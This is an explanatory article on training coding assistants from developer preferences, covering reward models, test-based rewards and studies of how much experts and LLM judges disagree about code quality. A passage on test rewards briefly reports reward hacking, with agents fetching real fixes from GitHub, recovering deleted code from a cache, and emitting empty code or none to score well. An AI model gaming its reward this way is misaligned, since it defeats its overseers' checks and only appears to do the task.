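# Aligning coding assistants when developers disagree about what good code is

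## How coding assistants learn from preferences, and what "good code" covers

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes, completes or edits code for a software developer. Early ones finished the line a developer was typing. Current ones, such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, also work as agents that take a bug report or feature request, read the project's files, make changes, run the program and try again when it fails. Companies build these assistants on large language models and train them partly on judgements about which of two answers is better. This training is complicated because competent developers disagree about how many comments a program needs, how long a function should be and how much protection a small tool deserves. Anyone trying to align a coding assistant, or make it do what its users want, therefore has to decide what to do when users want different things.

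### Working code and good code

Software engineers distinguish functional correctness, which is whether code does what somebody asked for, from non-functional quality. Non-functional quality covers everything else that makes code better or worse, including readability, style, length, speed, security, and how easily a colleague can change it later.

Functional correctness is easier to measure because a computer can run the code. A test is a small program that calls the code with chosen inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Most benchmarks for coding assistants use such tests, and a common score is pass@1, the share of problems that the first answer solves. The best scores on HumanEval, a well-known set of short programming problems, rose from single digits to above 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

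Tests are imperfect even at checking whether code works. *CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, cites earlier work in which extra tests exposed wrong programs that the original suites had missed. It also cites incorrect repairs that passed the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. Some suites also reject valid solutions. Still, two developers can look at a failing test together, and they will usually come to agree on what it means.

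Automated tools can judge only part of non-functional quality. Speed is measurable. A static checker, which inspects code without running it, can flag unused variables, unreachable code and some matters of style and complexity, and *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses such warnings as a training signal. But a checker applies only the rules someone has configured. A reader still has to judge whether a comment helps or a function is too clever.

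*CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) names five "coding preferences" to consider alongside correctness: following instructions, explaining the code, efficiency, readability and coding style. An LLM judge, a language model that compares or scores answers in place of a person, gave each answer one to five points against a written rubric. To earn five for readability, code needs comprehensive comments that make it accessible to all users. Many experienced developers would call such comments clutter, so whoever wrote the rubric had already taken a side on how much to comment.

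### A password-reset link, written twice

Suppose a developer asks for a function that creates a password-reset link, the kind a website emails to people who have forgotten their password. The link carries a token, a long random string, and whoever presents the token may set a new password. Here is a short answer in Python:

```python
def reset_link(user):
    t = f"{random.getrandbits(128):032x}"
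    save_reset(user, t, hours=24)
    return f"{BASE_URL}/reset?t={t}"
```

And a long one:

```python
def create_password_reset_link(user):
    """Create a link that lets the user choose a new password.

    The link works for one hour.
    """
    # Whoever holds the token can take over the account, so it
    # comes from the operating system's secure generator.
    token = secrets.token_hex(16)
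    save_reset(user, token, hours=1)

    query = urlencode({"token": token})
    return f"{BASE_URL}/reset?{query}"
```

Both versions work and will pass a test that creates a link, follows it and sets a new password. Their tokens also look alike, since each is 32 hexadecimal characters.

The names, the comments and the separate step for building the query are mostly matters of taste. A developer who thinks `t` is a perfectly good name for a variable that lives for three lines is not making a mistake. (If the team's style guide demands a description at the top of every function, that part stops being taste and becomes a rule of the project.)

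How long a password reset link should stay valid depends on the project. A day may suit a hobby forum whose members read email in the evening, but it is long for a bank. In a 2016 post on account recovery, the security firm Paragon Initiative Enterprises even suggested letting users turn off automated resets altogether, and considering making that the default where users are at high risk.

The short version has a vulnerability, a flaw an attacker can exploit, in how it generates random numbers. It uses Python's `random` module, which relies on the Mersenne Twister, an algorithm meant for simulations. Anyone who has 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can reconstruct the generator's internal state and predict everything it will produce next. Each token uses four outputs, so an attacker who requests 156 resets for their own account, with nothing else drawing on the generator in between, can compute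 the next token. They can then request a reset for someone else's account and take it over without seeing the email. The public catalogue of such flaws lists this one as CWE-338. The `secrets` module instead uses a cryptographically secure generator, designed so that past outputs don't help predict the next one. Paragon Initiative Enterprises observed that many existing reset systems did not always use a secure generator.

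Replacing the token line in the short version with a call to `secrets.token_hex(16)` would remove this flaw and keep the function just as short. Security and style are linked in these two answers only because of how they were written, but a person choosing between them can't pick the style of one and the security of the other.

### From raw text to preferences

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing and code. It can then continue a program but does not reliably do what a user asks. In the next stage, called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good answers.

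Coding assistants then learn from preference pairs, each of which consists of two answers to the same request and a label recording which one was preferred. Some labels come from paid workers and others from LLM judges. Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Ordinary use produces similar data. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how Cursor trains its autocomplete, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on which suggestions developers accept and which they reject. Each acceptance or rejection is a judgment of a single suggestion, since the developer saw no alternative to compare it with.

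A label is one bit, and the usual way to get a training signal out of many such bits is to fit a reward model, a model that gives each answer a score. The Bradley-Terry formula connects scores to labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(A) - r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until the formula's probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, so if 70 of 100 raters choose the long reset function, its best-fitting lead is about 0.85 points.

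The formula assumes that each answer has one score shared by all raters. It has no term for who is judging, so the choices of thirty people who would pick the short function every time are indistinguishable from thirty mistakes by people who agree with the majority. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that a high reward therefore means that most people think the answer is good.

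Once a laboratory has a reward model, it can use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the instruction-tuned model. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this classical sequence and a shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a reference copy of the model. DPO is still derived from the Bradley-Terry model, with the assistant's own shift in probability in place of r, so it keeps the assumption of one shared score.

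### Rewards from running tests

Running tests on the code provides another source of reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which an answer that passes six of ten tests earns 0.6. The textbook stresses that, unlike human preferences, this reward is always the same for the same code, and adds that nobody can fool a well-written test suite.

That last claim looks too optimistic. Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model team, found that agents in training reconnected their copy of a project to GitHub to fetch the real fix. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code editor company Cursor, describes a similar case in which a model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. The tests in such cases may be sound, but training rewards passing them, and an agent can pass by looking up what it was meant to work out.

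Test rewards also don't distinguish between the two reset functions unless someone writes a test for predictable tokens. But rewarding quality alone, without tests, goes wrong faster. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model trained only for code quality began to produce empty code or bare comments because these scored highly. In another experiment, on security, models learned to avoid insecure code by writing no code at all.

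The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends basing the reward on the results of running the code wherever possible, reserving preference rewards for secondary goals, and, if possible, giving them only to code that works.

Recent reports from AI labs broadly follow this division of labour, but the labs use preferences at different stages of training. Qwen uses them early when training Qwen3-Coder-Next. For each request, it samples several answers from its strongest in-house models, and a trained judging model compares every possible pair for accuracy, usefulness and conversational style. Qwen3-Coder-Next then trains on the ranked answers. Reinforcement learning on unit tests comes afterwards, with tasks that include writing secure code and repairing vulnerabilities. So pairwise preferences mostly shape how the assistant talks, while test results are the main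 influence on its code.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more mixed reward that covers correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, with auxiliary rewards for coding style and communication. The team also watched for odd habits and added rewards to discourage them, for instance when the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments. Other things equal, a reward for succinctness would seem to favour the short reset function, while the readability rubric of Weyssow and colleagues favours the long one.

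KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Kuaishou, describes a scoring system that gives tests the most weight. An agent gets full marks only if it fixes the fault and breaks nothing that worked before. A judge model that the team trained on human annotations adds marks for good process, such as re-running the relevant tests after the fix.

Live users can supply reward too. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor turns users' responses into training signals and ships a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They call the signal noisy. It also misses some important problems. The short reset function would sit in a codebase for years without complaints until someone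 attacked it.

### Four reasons why two developers disagree

When one developer picks the short function and another picks the long one, what the assistant should do depends on why they disagree, but the preference labels don't record the reason.

The disagreement may be a matter of taste. One developer finds the comments patronising, the other finds them considerate, and no further fact would make them agree. The assistant then has nothing to correct and should write code the way its user likes it, which it can often learn from the user's existing code.

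The two developers may also disagree because they work in different circumstances. If they swapped jobs, they would swap answers, and the developer from the hobby forum would want the bank's link to expire in an hour. In this case the assistant needs information about the project more than about the person, so it should read the surrounding code or ask. Requests often give it little detail. The tasks in Cursor's internal benchmark, which come from its engineers' real sessions, have a median description of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks, and Cursor notes that real requests often allow several valid designs.

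Some disagreements come from differences in expertise rather than taste. Suppose two functions produce tokens that look alike, but the shorter one uses a predictable generator. A developer who has never heard of predictable generators will reasonably choose the shorter function, while a security engineer will reject it. The first developer would probably switch after a one-sentence explanation, so it would be odd to give both preferences equal weight. Counting votes works poorly here because the people who know about the flaw may well be outnumbered. The assistant should use the secure generator and briefly explain why. But expertise in one subject doesn't carry over to every other, and the security engineer may know less than the hobbyist about what that forum's members will tolerate.

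Finally, people are inconsistent. The same rater can choose differently between the same two answers on different days, because of fatigue or because the answers appeared in the other order. Such labels don't reflect a stable preference, so it is sensible to average repeated judgements or discard the doubtful ones. This is the only kind of disagreement that Bradley-Terry describes well, since it treats disagreement as random variation around a shared score. When training its judge to spot faulty agent behaviour, the KwaiKAT team kept only labels with full evidence behind them and removed the ambiguous ones. That seems right for checking whether an agent broke a written rule. Applied to questions of comments or length, the same filter would remove many of the pairs on which developers actually differ, and the remaining data would overstate how much they agree.

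## How much developers disagree about code

Estimating how much developers disagree therefore requires studies that also keep the doubtful ratings. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected such ratings for 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solve the same problem but differ in commenting, modularity, complexity or readability. In an initial survey, 25 professional developers confirmed that project and company requirements influence how they handle all four.

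The raters were 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. To qualify, they had to correctly identify which program in each of eight pairs had more comments, was more modular or was more complex. In the main task, they saw the problem, the two programs and a line explaining how they differed, for instance that one used minimal commenting and the other extensive commenting. They then rated which program they would choose in their daily work on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral point. Three raters judged each pair.

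| Axis | How the two programs differ | Mean gap between two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting | Share of lines that are comments | 1.93 |
| Modularity | Functions and modules per line of code | 1.81 |
| Complexity | How quickly running time and memory use grow with the input | 1.67 |
| Readability | A score built from features such as line length and number of loops | 1.49 |
| All pairs | | 1.74 |

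In one pair, both versions compute Fibonacci numbers, but version A has few comments and version B has many. The three experts answered 5, 1 and 1. The gaps between their answers are 4, 4 and 0 points, which average 2.67. The figures in the table are averages of such gaps over all the pairs.

### Compared with random ratings

On commenting, two experts who had looked at the same pair differed by 1.93 on average, about as much as if they had ignored the code and each picked a whole number from 0 to 5 at random. Two random picks have 36 equally likely combinations. The gaps across these add up to 70, so the average gap is 70/36, or about 1.94.

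That doesn't mean the experts rated at random, because real ratings need not spread evenly over the scale. Random ratings would differ by only 0.5 on average if everyone chose between 2 and 3, but by 2.5 if everyone chose between 0 and 5. A fairer comparison would be the average gap between two ratings drawn at random from all the commenting ratings, whichever pairs they belong to, but Mokhova and colleagues don't report it. They deliberately left out measures of agreement, because they saw no sense in looking for a correct answer to a question of taste. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, likewise warn that agreement isn't necessarily meaningful when people rate by preference. But a measure of agreement can describe how much of their taste people share without assuming that anyone is right.

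The published gap at least sets an upper limit on agreement beyond chance. A simple measure of that agreement is 1 minus the ratio of the observed gap to the gap expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. On this rating scale, independent ratings can differ by at most 2.5 points on average, so agreement on commenting can't exceed 1 − 1.93/2.5, or 0.23. The real figure is lower, because reaching 0.23 would require every expert to have a strong preference on every pair, and they didn't. For readability, the upper limit is 0.40.

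The gap also combines which program experts prefer with how strongly they prefer it. Two experts who answer 0 and 2 would choose the same program, while two who answer 2 and 3 would choose different ones, even though their answers are closer together. A preference pair records only which program was chosen, so we can't tell from the table how often two experts would have given a pair opposite labels.

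Developers with consistent preferences can differ from one another as much as random ratings would. Suppose half of all developers want few comments and always answer 0 or 1, while the other half want many and always answer 4 or 5. Two developers picked at random would then be 2.25 points apart on average, which is further than if everyone had answered at random. An assistant that knew which camp its user belonged to could please nearly everyone, whereas knowing the user would not help if the ratings were random. Each expert rated roughly 90 or 180 pairs, so the data could show whether individuals consistently lean one way, but Mokhova and colleagues give no breakdown by rater.

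### What the experts were comparing

For the commenting and modularity pairs, the researchers had a small language model, CodeGemma-7B, rewrite existing low-scoring programs to score high, then reviewed the results by hand. About 14% of the rewritten programs gave different output from the originals, which the researchers traced to random test values and minor formatting. The complexity and readability pairs came from public collections of human-written code.

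So the commenting ratings partly reflect how one small model writes comments. In the Fibonacci pair, one comment in the heavily commented version just repeats the code below it, which returns 0 if n is 1. None of the comments mention that both versions crash when n is 0. A developer who rejects the heavily commented version may not object to comments that explain why the code does something. Developers might agree more, or less, about comments written by good engineers.

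Telling the raters which program had "extensive commenting" may also have affected their ratings. With such a label, which nobody gets in ordinary work, it is easier to apply a general rule instead of reading the code. The raters also had no project to think about, whereas a user in a real session knows what the code is for. Asked what they would choose in daily work, a person who maintains a bank's systems and a person who writes one-off scripts would be thinking of different work, which probably explains some of the measured disagreement.

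The experts' written reasons show that they let one axis affect their judgment of another. In one complexity pair, both programs find the longest subsequence that two strings share, but only the slow version's running time grows exponentially with the length of the strings. On a scale where higher numbers favour the fast version, the experts answered 2, 3 and 5. The one who answered 2 leaned towards the slow version because its comments were more precise. The one who answered 3 leaned towards the fast version but complained that it lacked comments to explain the steps. Both were supposed to be judging complexity, but they also considered commenting, the subject on which the experts disagreed most.

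Mokhova and colleagues tested only Python, and they list security and maintainability among the things they left out. Studying security would need a different design, because developers often fail to notice vulnerabilities.

### Language models on the same pairs

The same researchers gave the pairs to 13 language models. They asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then, in a new session, between two programs that fit those descriptions. A model that chose at random would match its own stated preference on half of the pairs. GPT-5-mini did so on 25%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Flash on 35%, so these models mostly chose the program that went against their stated preference. Asking both questions in one conversation didn't improve the results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell to 15%.

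Contradictions like these are not always mistakes. A person can favour thorough comments in principle and still reject a program whose comments repeat the code. But they mean that these models' stated preferences about code are a poor way to predict what they will choose.

Some smaller models looked far more consistent. Qwen3-8B matched its stated preference on 90% of the pairs, but when the researchers swapped the order of the two options, it still gave the same letter every time. It was choosing by position, which made its answers look consistent. GPT-5-mini chose the same option after the swap 63% of the time, somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 35% of the time, so it chose the same position more often than the same option.

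Five of the models then rated the pairs on the experts' scale from 0 to 5. Most of them favored the ends of the scale, but GPT-5-mini's ratings were spread out much as the experts' were. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the experts, a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical, was 0.12 overall and 0.04 on readability. But its ratings of individual pairs were inaccurate, missing the experts' average rating by 1.85 points overall and by 2.31 on commenting. A program could match the experts' spread without using the code at all, by drawing ratings at random in the right proportions.

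Mokhova and colleagues also read 20 complexity pairs on which at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5-mini. They found that the model assumed facts the problem didn't state, or judged on something other than complexity, and they call some of its reasoning brittle. One of their examples is less clear-cut. GPT-5-mini strongly preferred bubble sort, a slow sorting method, to merge sort, a fast one, on the grounds that this particular merge sort kept removing items from the front of a list, which is wasteful in Python. That is true, although this merge sort would still be much faster on a long list. Two of the three experts also leaned towards bubble sort.

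### Why the models' figures look better than the experts'

Overall, Qwen3-Coder-30B differed from the experts by 1.25 points, while the experts differed from each other by 1.74 points. These figures come from different formulas, so they don't show that the model agrees with developers better than developers agree among themselves. Mokhova and colleagues measured the gap between one expert and another for the experts, but the distance to the average of all three experts for a model. An average is easier to get close to because it tends to lie near the middle of the scale.

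The experts rated the Fibonacci pair 5, 1 and 1, for an average of 2.33. GPT-5-mini answered 3, which is two points from each expert's rating but only 0.67 from their average.

The dice example shows how large this effect can be. If three people rate at random, a model that answers 2 to every pair will miss their average by 0.89 points. That is less than half the 1.94 points that separate two of the people, even though the model has learned nothing. Something similar may have happened on readability. Qwen3-Coder-30B came closest of the five models to the experts' average there, at 1.02 points, but the rank correlation between its ratings and theirs was only 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was further off, at 1.29 points, but had a correlation of 0.32. Over all four axes Claude's correlation was 0.45, so the experts' ratings contain a shared pattern that a model can pick up, despite their disagreements.

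*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compares each human rater with the median of the other raters, which gives humans the same advantage as a model that is compared with the panel's median. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one panel, nine computer science students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code. The model Mistral Large scored 0.28 against the panel's median, while the students scored only 0.23 against each other. But when each student was compared with the median of the others, the students scored 0.40. Mistral's shortfall could be due to chance, but the much newer Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19, clearly below the students. Two systems that combine several model judgements did about as well as a student.

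The students agreed little about readability, with an alpha of 0.23. Fewer than half of the snippets got the median score from at least five of the nine students. Agreement was higher when other raters judged whether a written summary covered what a piece of code does, with alpha averaging 0.75.

### Ten colleagues who mostly agreed

Readability has been studied for longer than the other three axes, and findings on how much people agree about it vary a good deal. Buse and Weimer had 120 people, mostly computer science students, rate 100 short Java snippets. They deliberately left readability undefined to capture people's unguided notions of it. The raters agreed significantly, "but not to an overwhelming extent" (2010 paper, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, 2026). One four-line snippet received scores of both 1 and 5 out of 5. It is short, but it has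 no indentation and its names aren't very informative, so each rater's score probably depended on which of these features they cared about.

In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) had 390 programmers of varied experience label 120 AI-generated Java snippets and found little agreement. For *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), they recruited a more uniform group of ten Java developers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, who had all worked on the same codebase. Each rated the same 30 snippets, and they agreed well on readability, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78. This measure is near 1 when the differences in ratings come from the snippets and near 0 when they come from the raters. The developers agreed about as well on length (0.78) and on whether the functionality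 was sensibly separated (0.81), less well on naming (0.67), and not at all on the visual balance of the colours on the screen (−0.03), a question they seem not to have understood.

Sergeyuk and colleagues think the shared background made the difference, and suggest that an assistant may be able to match developers' idea of readability only within one company or a like-minded group. That seems plausible, because people who review each other's code for years will settle on some conventions. If so, it would make sense to fit an assistant to a team.

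Sergeyuk and colleagues don't say whether their intraclass correlation of 0.78 describes the reliability of one rater or of the average of all ten. If it is for one rater, these coworkers agreed strikingly well. If it is for the average, a standard conversion gives 0.78/(10 − 9 × 0.78), or about 0.26, for a single developer, which is hardly better than the nine students' 0.23. The reverse conversion turns the students' 0.23 into roughly 0.73 for the average of nine. These comparisons are rough because alpha and the intraclass correlation are different measures. The two groups may therefore have agreed to very different degrees, or to much the same degree with the results reported in two ways. Sergeyuk and colleagues also point out that their earlier study had many missing ratings, which may have lowered its result.

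The task also differed. Developers who rate snippets one at a time see both good and bad code, and can agree that a tangled function is worse than a tidy one. In the study by Mokhova and colleagues, both programs are meant to be reasonable, which removes much of that easy agreement. Developers who agree on what is unreadable may still want different amounts of commenting in readable code.

### Disagreeing with oneself

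All these figures compare one person with another, so they also include each person's own inconsistency. In *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025) looked for inconsistency within single raters in two well-known datasets: Buse and Weimer's, and the ratings of 200 Java methods by nine students, the panel that He and colleagues used. From each dataset they drew 384 pairs of different snippets, with both snippets in a pair scored by the same rater. Two of the researchers then looked for any reason in the code that could explain the scores, including reasons they didn't agree with, and a third settled their disagreements. They found no reason for 121 pairs (32%) in Buse and Weimer's data and 90 pairs (23%) in the students' data.

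Vitale and colleagues sum this up as "Up to a third of the evaluations are self-contradictory", which is a stronger claim than their method supports. No rater saw the same code twice. The researchers judged whether a rater's scores for two different snippets contradicted each other, and on the students' data the two researchers initially disagreed about 59 of the 384 pairs. In the example they print, a rater called one snippet neutral and a similar one readable, which may be a difference of a single point. The method can also miss inconsistency, since someone who answers at random will often give two scores that look consistent.

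The same study shows that raters also differ from each other. Vitale and colleagues calculated how well an ideal predictor would do if it gave every snippet its most common label. Averaged over raters, it identified 49% of the "unreadable" judgements in Buse and Weimer's data and 42% in the students' data. The rest came from people in the minority on that snippet, either because they read code differently or because their judgement was off that day, and a single rating isn't enough to tell which.

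Repeated ratings can partly separate real differences of opinion from raters' own inconsistency. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. None of the texts were code. The tasks included spotting offensive language and judging sentiment, and the researchers picked texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Two different workers gave the same label 66.7% of the time, and a single worker gave the same label both times 74.2% of the time. A worker's own earlier label was therefore only a slightly better guide to their later one than another worker's label, and much of the apparent disagreement between workers came from individuals being inconsistent.

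Abercrombie and colleagues also hoped that repeated ratings would show why people disagree. They reasoned that if people differ from each other but stick to their own answers, the question is a matter of perspective, and that if people also change their own answers, the question is ambiguous or the raters were careless. They had experts mark each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the marks had no clear relation to the pattern of agreement, and the experts barely agreed with each other on them. Repeated ratings can show how much of a disagreement is stable, but not whether it comes from taste, from different projects or from something one person knows and the other doesn't.

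For code, it would help just to know how much one developer's ratings vary over time. Two experts differed by 1.93 points on commenting. If an expert who saw the same pair again a few weeks later changed their rating by only half a point on average, most of that gap would be stable differences between people, which an assistant could learn. If the rating changed by 1.8 points, there would be almost nothing to learn, and training on one developer's choices would mostly mean training on noise.

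It would not be hard to study how consistently developers judge the same code. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who compared AI-written answers saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall rating, on a five-point scale, in 16 of 24 cases. The delay keeps people from answering from memory, and the reversal catches those who favour whichever answer comes first. With code, it would also make sense to tell raters one time that the program is for a bank and another time that it is for a hobby forum. If their ratings changed more than they do when the project stays the same, the difference would show how much their preferences depend on the project.

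## What people and automated judges reward when they compare code

A preference label depends on the setting of the comparison as well as on the rater and the project. The rater may be judging code that fills a gap in their own file, a long answer in a chat window or a finished web page. Each setting makes some qualities of the code easy to see and hides others, so labels from different settings don't measure the same thing, even if a lab later trains on all of them as "human preference".

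### Votes cast in an editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected votes from developers doing their own work. Its free extension for the VS Code editor shows two completions from different models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the upper one and Shift+Tab the lower one, and either counts as a vote. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions the system served. Developers who ignored both completions and kept typing cast no vote, so the votes cover only cases where at least one completion seemed worth using.

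Users took the upper of two completions 86% of the time. They typically spent six seconds before taking the upper one and nine before taking the lower one, so they weren't just pressing Tab by reflex. Chi and colleagues randomized the order, so this bias mostly cancels out when they rank ten models over thousands of votes, but it still affects individual labels. Suppose some users always take the upper completion, while the rest compare the two and take the one they like better. To produce the 86%, the first group would have to cast 72% of the votes, and only 64% of all labels would match what the voter would have chosen after comparing.

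The resulting ranking of models was almost unrelated to their scores on coding tests. Its rank correlation with three test-based benchmarks was at most 0.10, compared with 0.62 for coding votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chat answers. Results also depended on the kind of work. Of 90 win rates, 28 changed substantially between web development and algorithm problems, but only 6 did between Python and other languages. Some of those 28 changes are probably noise, because algorithm problems make up 18% of the data, or roughly 46 votes for each pair of models.

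### Votes cast after running the program

In the editor, users voted on code they had only read. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a website that runs both answers and shows the resulting web page, game or chart. Raters can click through the result and edit the code before they vote. The researchers argue that people can't judge code reliably by reading it. In their example, two photo gallery programs look equally reasonable as text, but in the browser one shows a neat grid of pictures and the other falls short.

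Fifteen LLM judges tried to predict about 4,700 human votes, choosing between A, B and a tie, first from the code alone and then with screenshots and program output as well. Thirteen did better with the added material. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 58.7% to 66.2% overall, and from 56.4% to 76.5% on diagrams. InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, so some models evidently handle the added material badly. The usual improvement makes sense if the raters voted largely on what appeared on the screen, which a judge must infer when it has only the code.

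Running code exposes many faults that are hard to spot by reading, but not faults that have no visible effect when it runs. Running both password-reset functions from the first section would give a rater no more reason to reject the one with predictable tokens, and the rater might pay less attention to the code. The things raters notice can be quite superficial. One user of the site asked for an event planner, checked that it could create an event, then complained that it looked boring and asked for emojis and "fun graphics".

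### Correctness and following instructions

Tests explain little of how people vote. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose in *SWE-IF* that the rest depends on how well a model follows instructions that have nothing to do with whether the code works. They wrote 30 such instructions that a program can check, such as keeping every line under a certain length, limiting the number of branches in a function or documenting code in a given format. They added these to existing programming problems, tested 31 models and compared the scores with the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), which are based on more than 800,000 coding votes.

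A weighted average of correctness and instruction following matched the ratings better than either did alone. On practical programming tasks, the best weight for instruction following was 40% for matching the ratings themselves and 70% for matching only the order of the models. Instruction following alone predicted the order better than correctness did on these tasks, while correctness did better on contest problems. The ratings include LMArena's correction for style, and switching it off didn't change the conclusions.

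This is weaker evidence than it looks. Zhong and colleagues picked the weights after seeing the ratings, so the weighted average could not fit them worse than either score alone. The best weight also moves from 40% to 70% depending on the statistic used, so it isn't a stable measure of how people trade one quality against the other. The LMArena voters never saw these tasks. Models that keep their lines short on request are probably also more careful with requests in general, and that may be what the voters liked. Still, the result is consistent with Copilot Arena's finding that tests miss much of what people reward.

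Extra instructions also made models solve fewer tasks. With five added instructions, the share of practical tasks that models solved at the first attempt fell by an average of 5.8% of its original value when the instructions came all at once, and by 9.3% when they came one at a time. The models' training had not changed, and none of the instructions asked for the program to behave differently.

### Do automated judges predict what developers choose?

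In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) used a method they call TRACE to test LLM judges on human votes from three settings, with about 500 pairs from each. The completions came from Copilot Arena, the chat answers from Chatbot Arena, and the edits from EDIT-Bench, where a developer highlights some code, says how to change it and picks one of two results. A typical chat answer was about fifty times as long as a typical completion, so chat voters had far more besides the code to judge.

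For completions, the researchers kept only votes for the lower of the two. In the simple model above, everyone who votes for the lower completion has compared both, so this filter removes the people who take whichever comes first. The remaining pairs are probably easier than average, since a developer who passes over the upper completion may have seen something clearly wrong with it.

The 13 judges were seven general-purpose models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), four models fine-tuned for judging, and two reward models. The reward models score each answer separately. The other 11 judges saw every pair in both orders, with instructions to ignore order and length. The best judges beat random guessing by 6 to 18 points, depending on the setting, counting only the pairs on which a judge chose the same answer in both orders.

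| Setting | Best judge | Matches the user's vote, when consistent | Share of pairs judged consistently | Majority of human annotators matches the user's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 82% | 83.3% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 | 67.4% | 36% | 70.0% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic | 56.1% | 57% | 66.7% |

The share of consistent verdicts in the fourth column is the second, stricter score that Mittal and colleagues report, divided by the first score. The stricter score falls as low as 19%, so it must count a changed or unusable verdict as an error.

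That share changes which judge looks best. Atla Selene 1 leads in chat, but it has a stable opinion on only about a third of the pairs. If it had to guess on the rest, it would match the user about 56% of the time. GPT-5 mini matches slightly fewer votes when it is consistent (65.6%), but it is consistent on 88% of pairs and would reach about 64% overall. In editing, Skywork Critic's 56.1% rests on roughly 285 pairs, which gives a standard error of 3 points. The luckiest of 13 judges could reach that with little or no ability to predict the votes. (The newest model in the test, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and current models may do better.)

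The human annotators labelled only 30 pairs per setting. Their majority matched the original user on 25 completions (83.3%), 21 chat answers (70.0%) and 20 edits. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 93% in completion and 52% to 83% in chat. A majority also has an advantage over a single judge, because one person's mistake doesn't decide the verdict. The comparison suggests that people predict each other better than the judges do, but not by how much, and in chat the difference could easily be zero.

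Even people were often wrong about what another developer had chosen. Such errors are to be expected if developers want different things, and they suggest a limit on how well any judge can do without knowing who is asking. A judge that matches two-thirds of chat users may be fairly close to that limit, so a low score doesn't by itself mean that a judge rewards the wrong things. To find that out, one has to check whether its errors tend to favor particular kinds of code.

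### Comparing the reasons behind the choices

Mittal and colleagues did this in three steps, the first of which was to draw up a list of criteria. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers and proposed ways they differed, while three engineers wrote down why they chose one answer over the other in 30 pairs from each setting. Merging the results left ten criteria for each setting. One criterion for completions is "Explicitness and Clarity", which they illustrate with `user_count = len(users)` at the high end and `uc = len(u)` at the low end.

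Next, GPT-5.1 marked which answer in each pair did better on each criterion, or whether they were equal. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict the human votes from these marks, and a separate one to predict each judge's verdicts. Each regression gives every criterion a weight, which measures how much doing better on it raises an answer's chance of winning when the other criteria are equal. If a criterion's weight is higher for a judge than for the human votes, the judge overvalues it compared with the users.

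Taking the judges together, 8 of the 30 criteria had significantly different weights. Mittal and colleagues discuss five of these:

- In completion, judges gave too little weight to explicitness and clarity, and too much to whether the code matches the expected behaviour.
- In editing, they again gave too little weight to explicitness and clarity.
- In chat, they gave too much weight to explaining the code, and too little to detailed solutions suited to the user's field.

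For completions, the researchers suspect that judges stick to what they can verify from the code, whereas clarity may depend on team conventions that the developer knows and the judge doesn't. In one example, a function that processes a list of stock prices, the developer chose the version that writes out the first case explicitly, while five of eight judges chose the more compact one.

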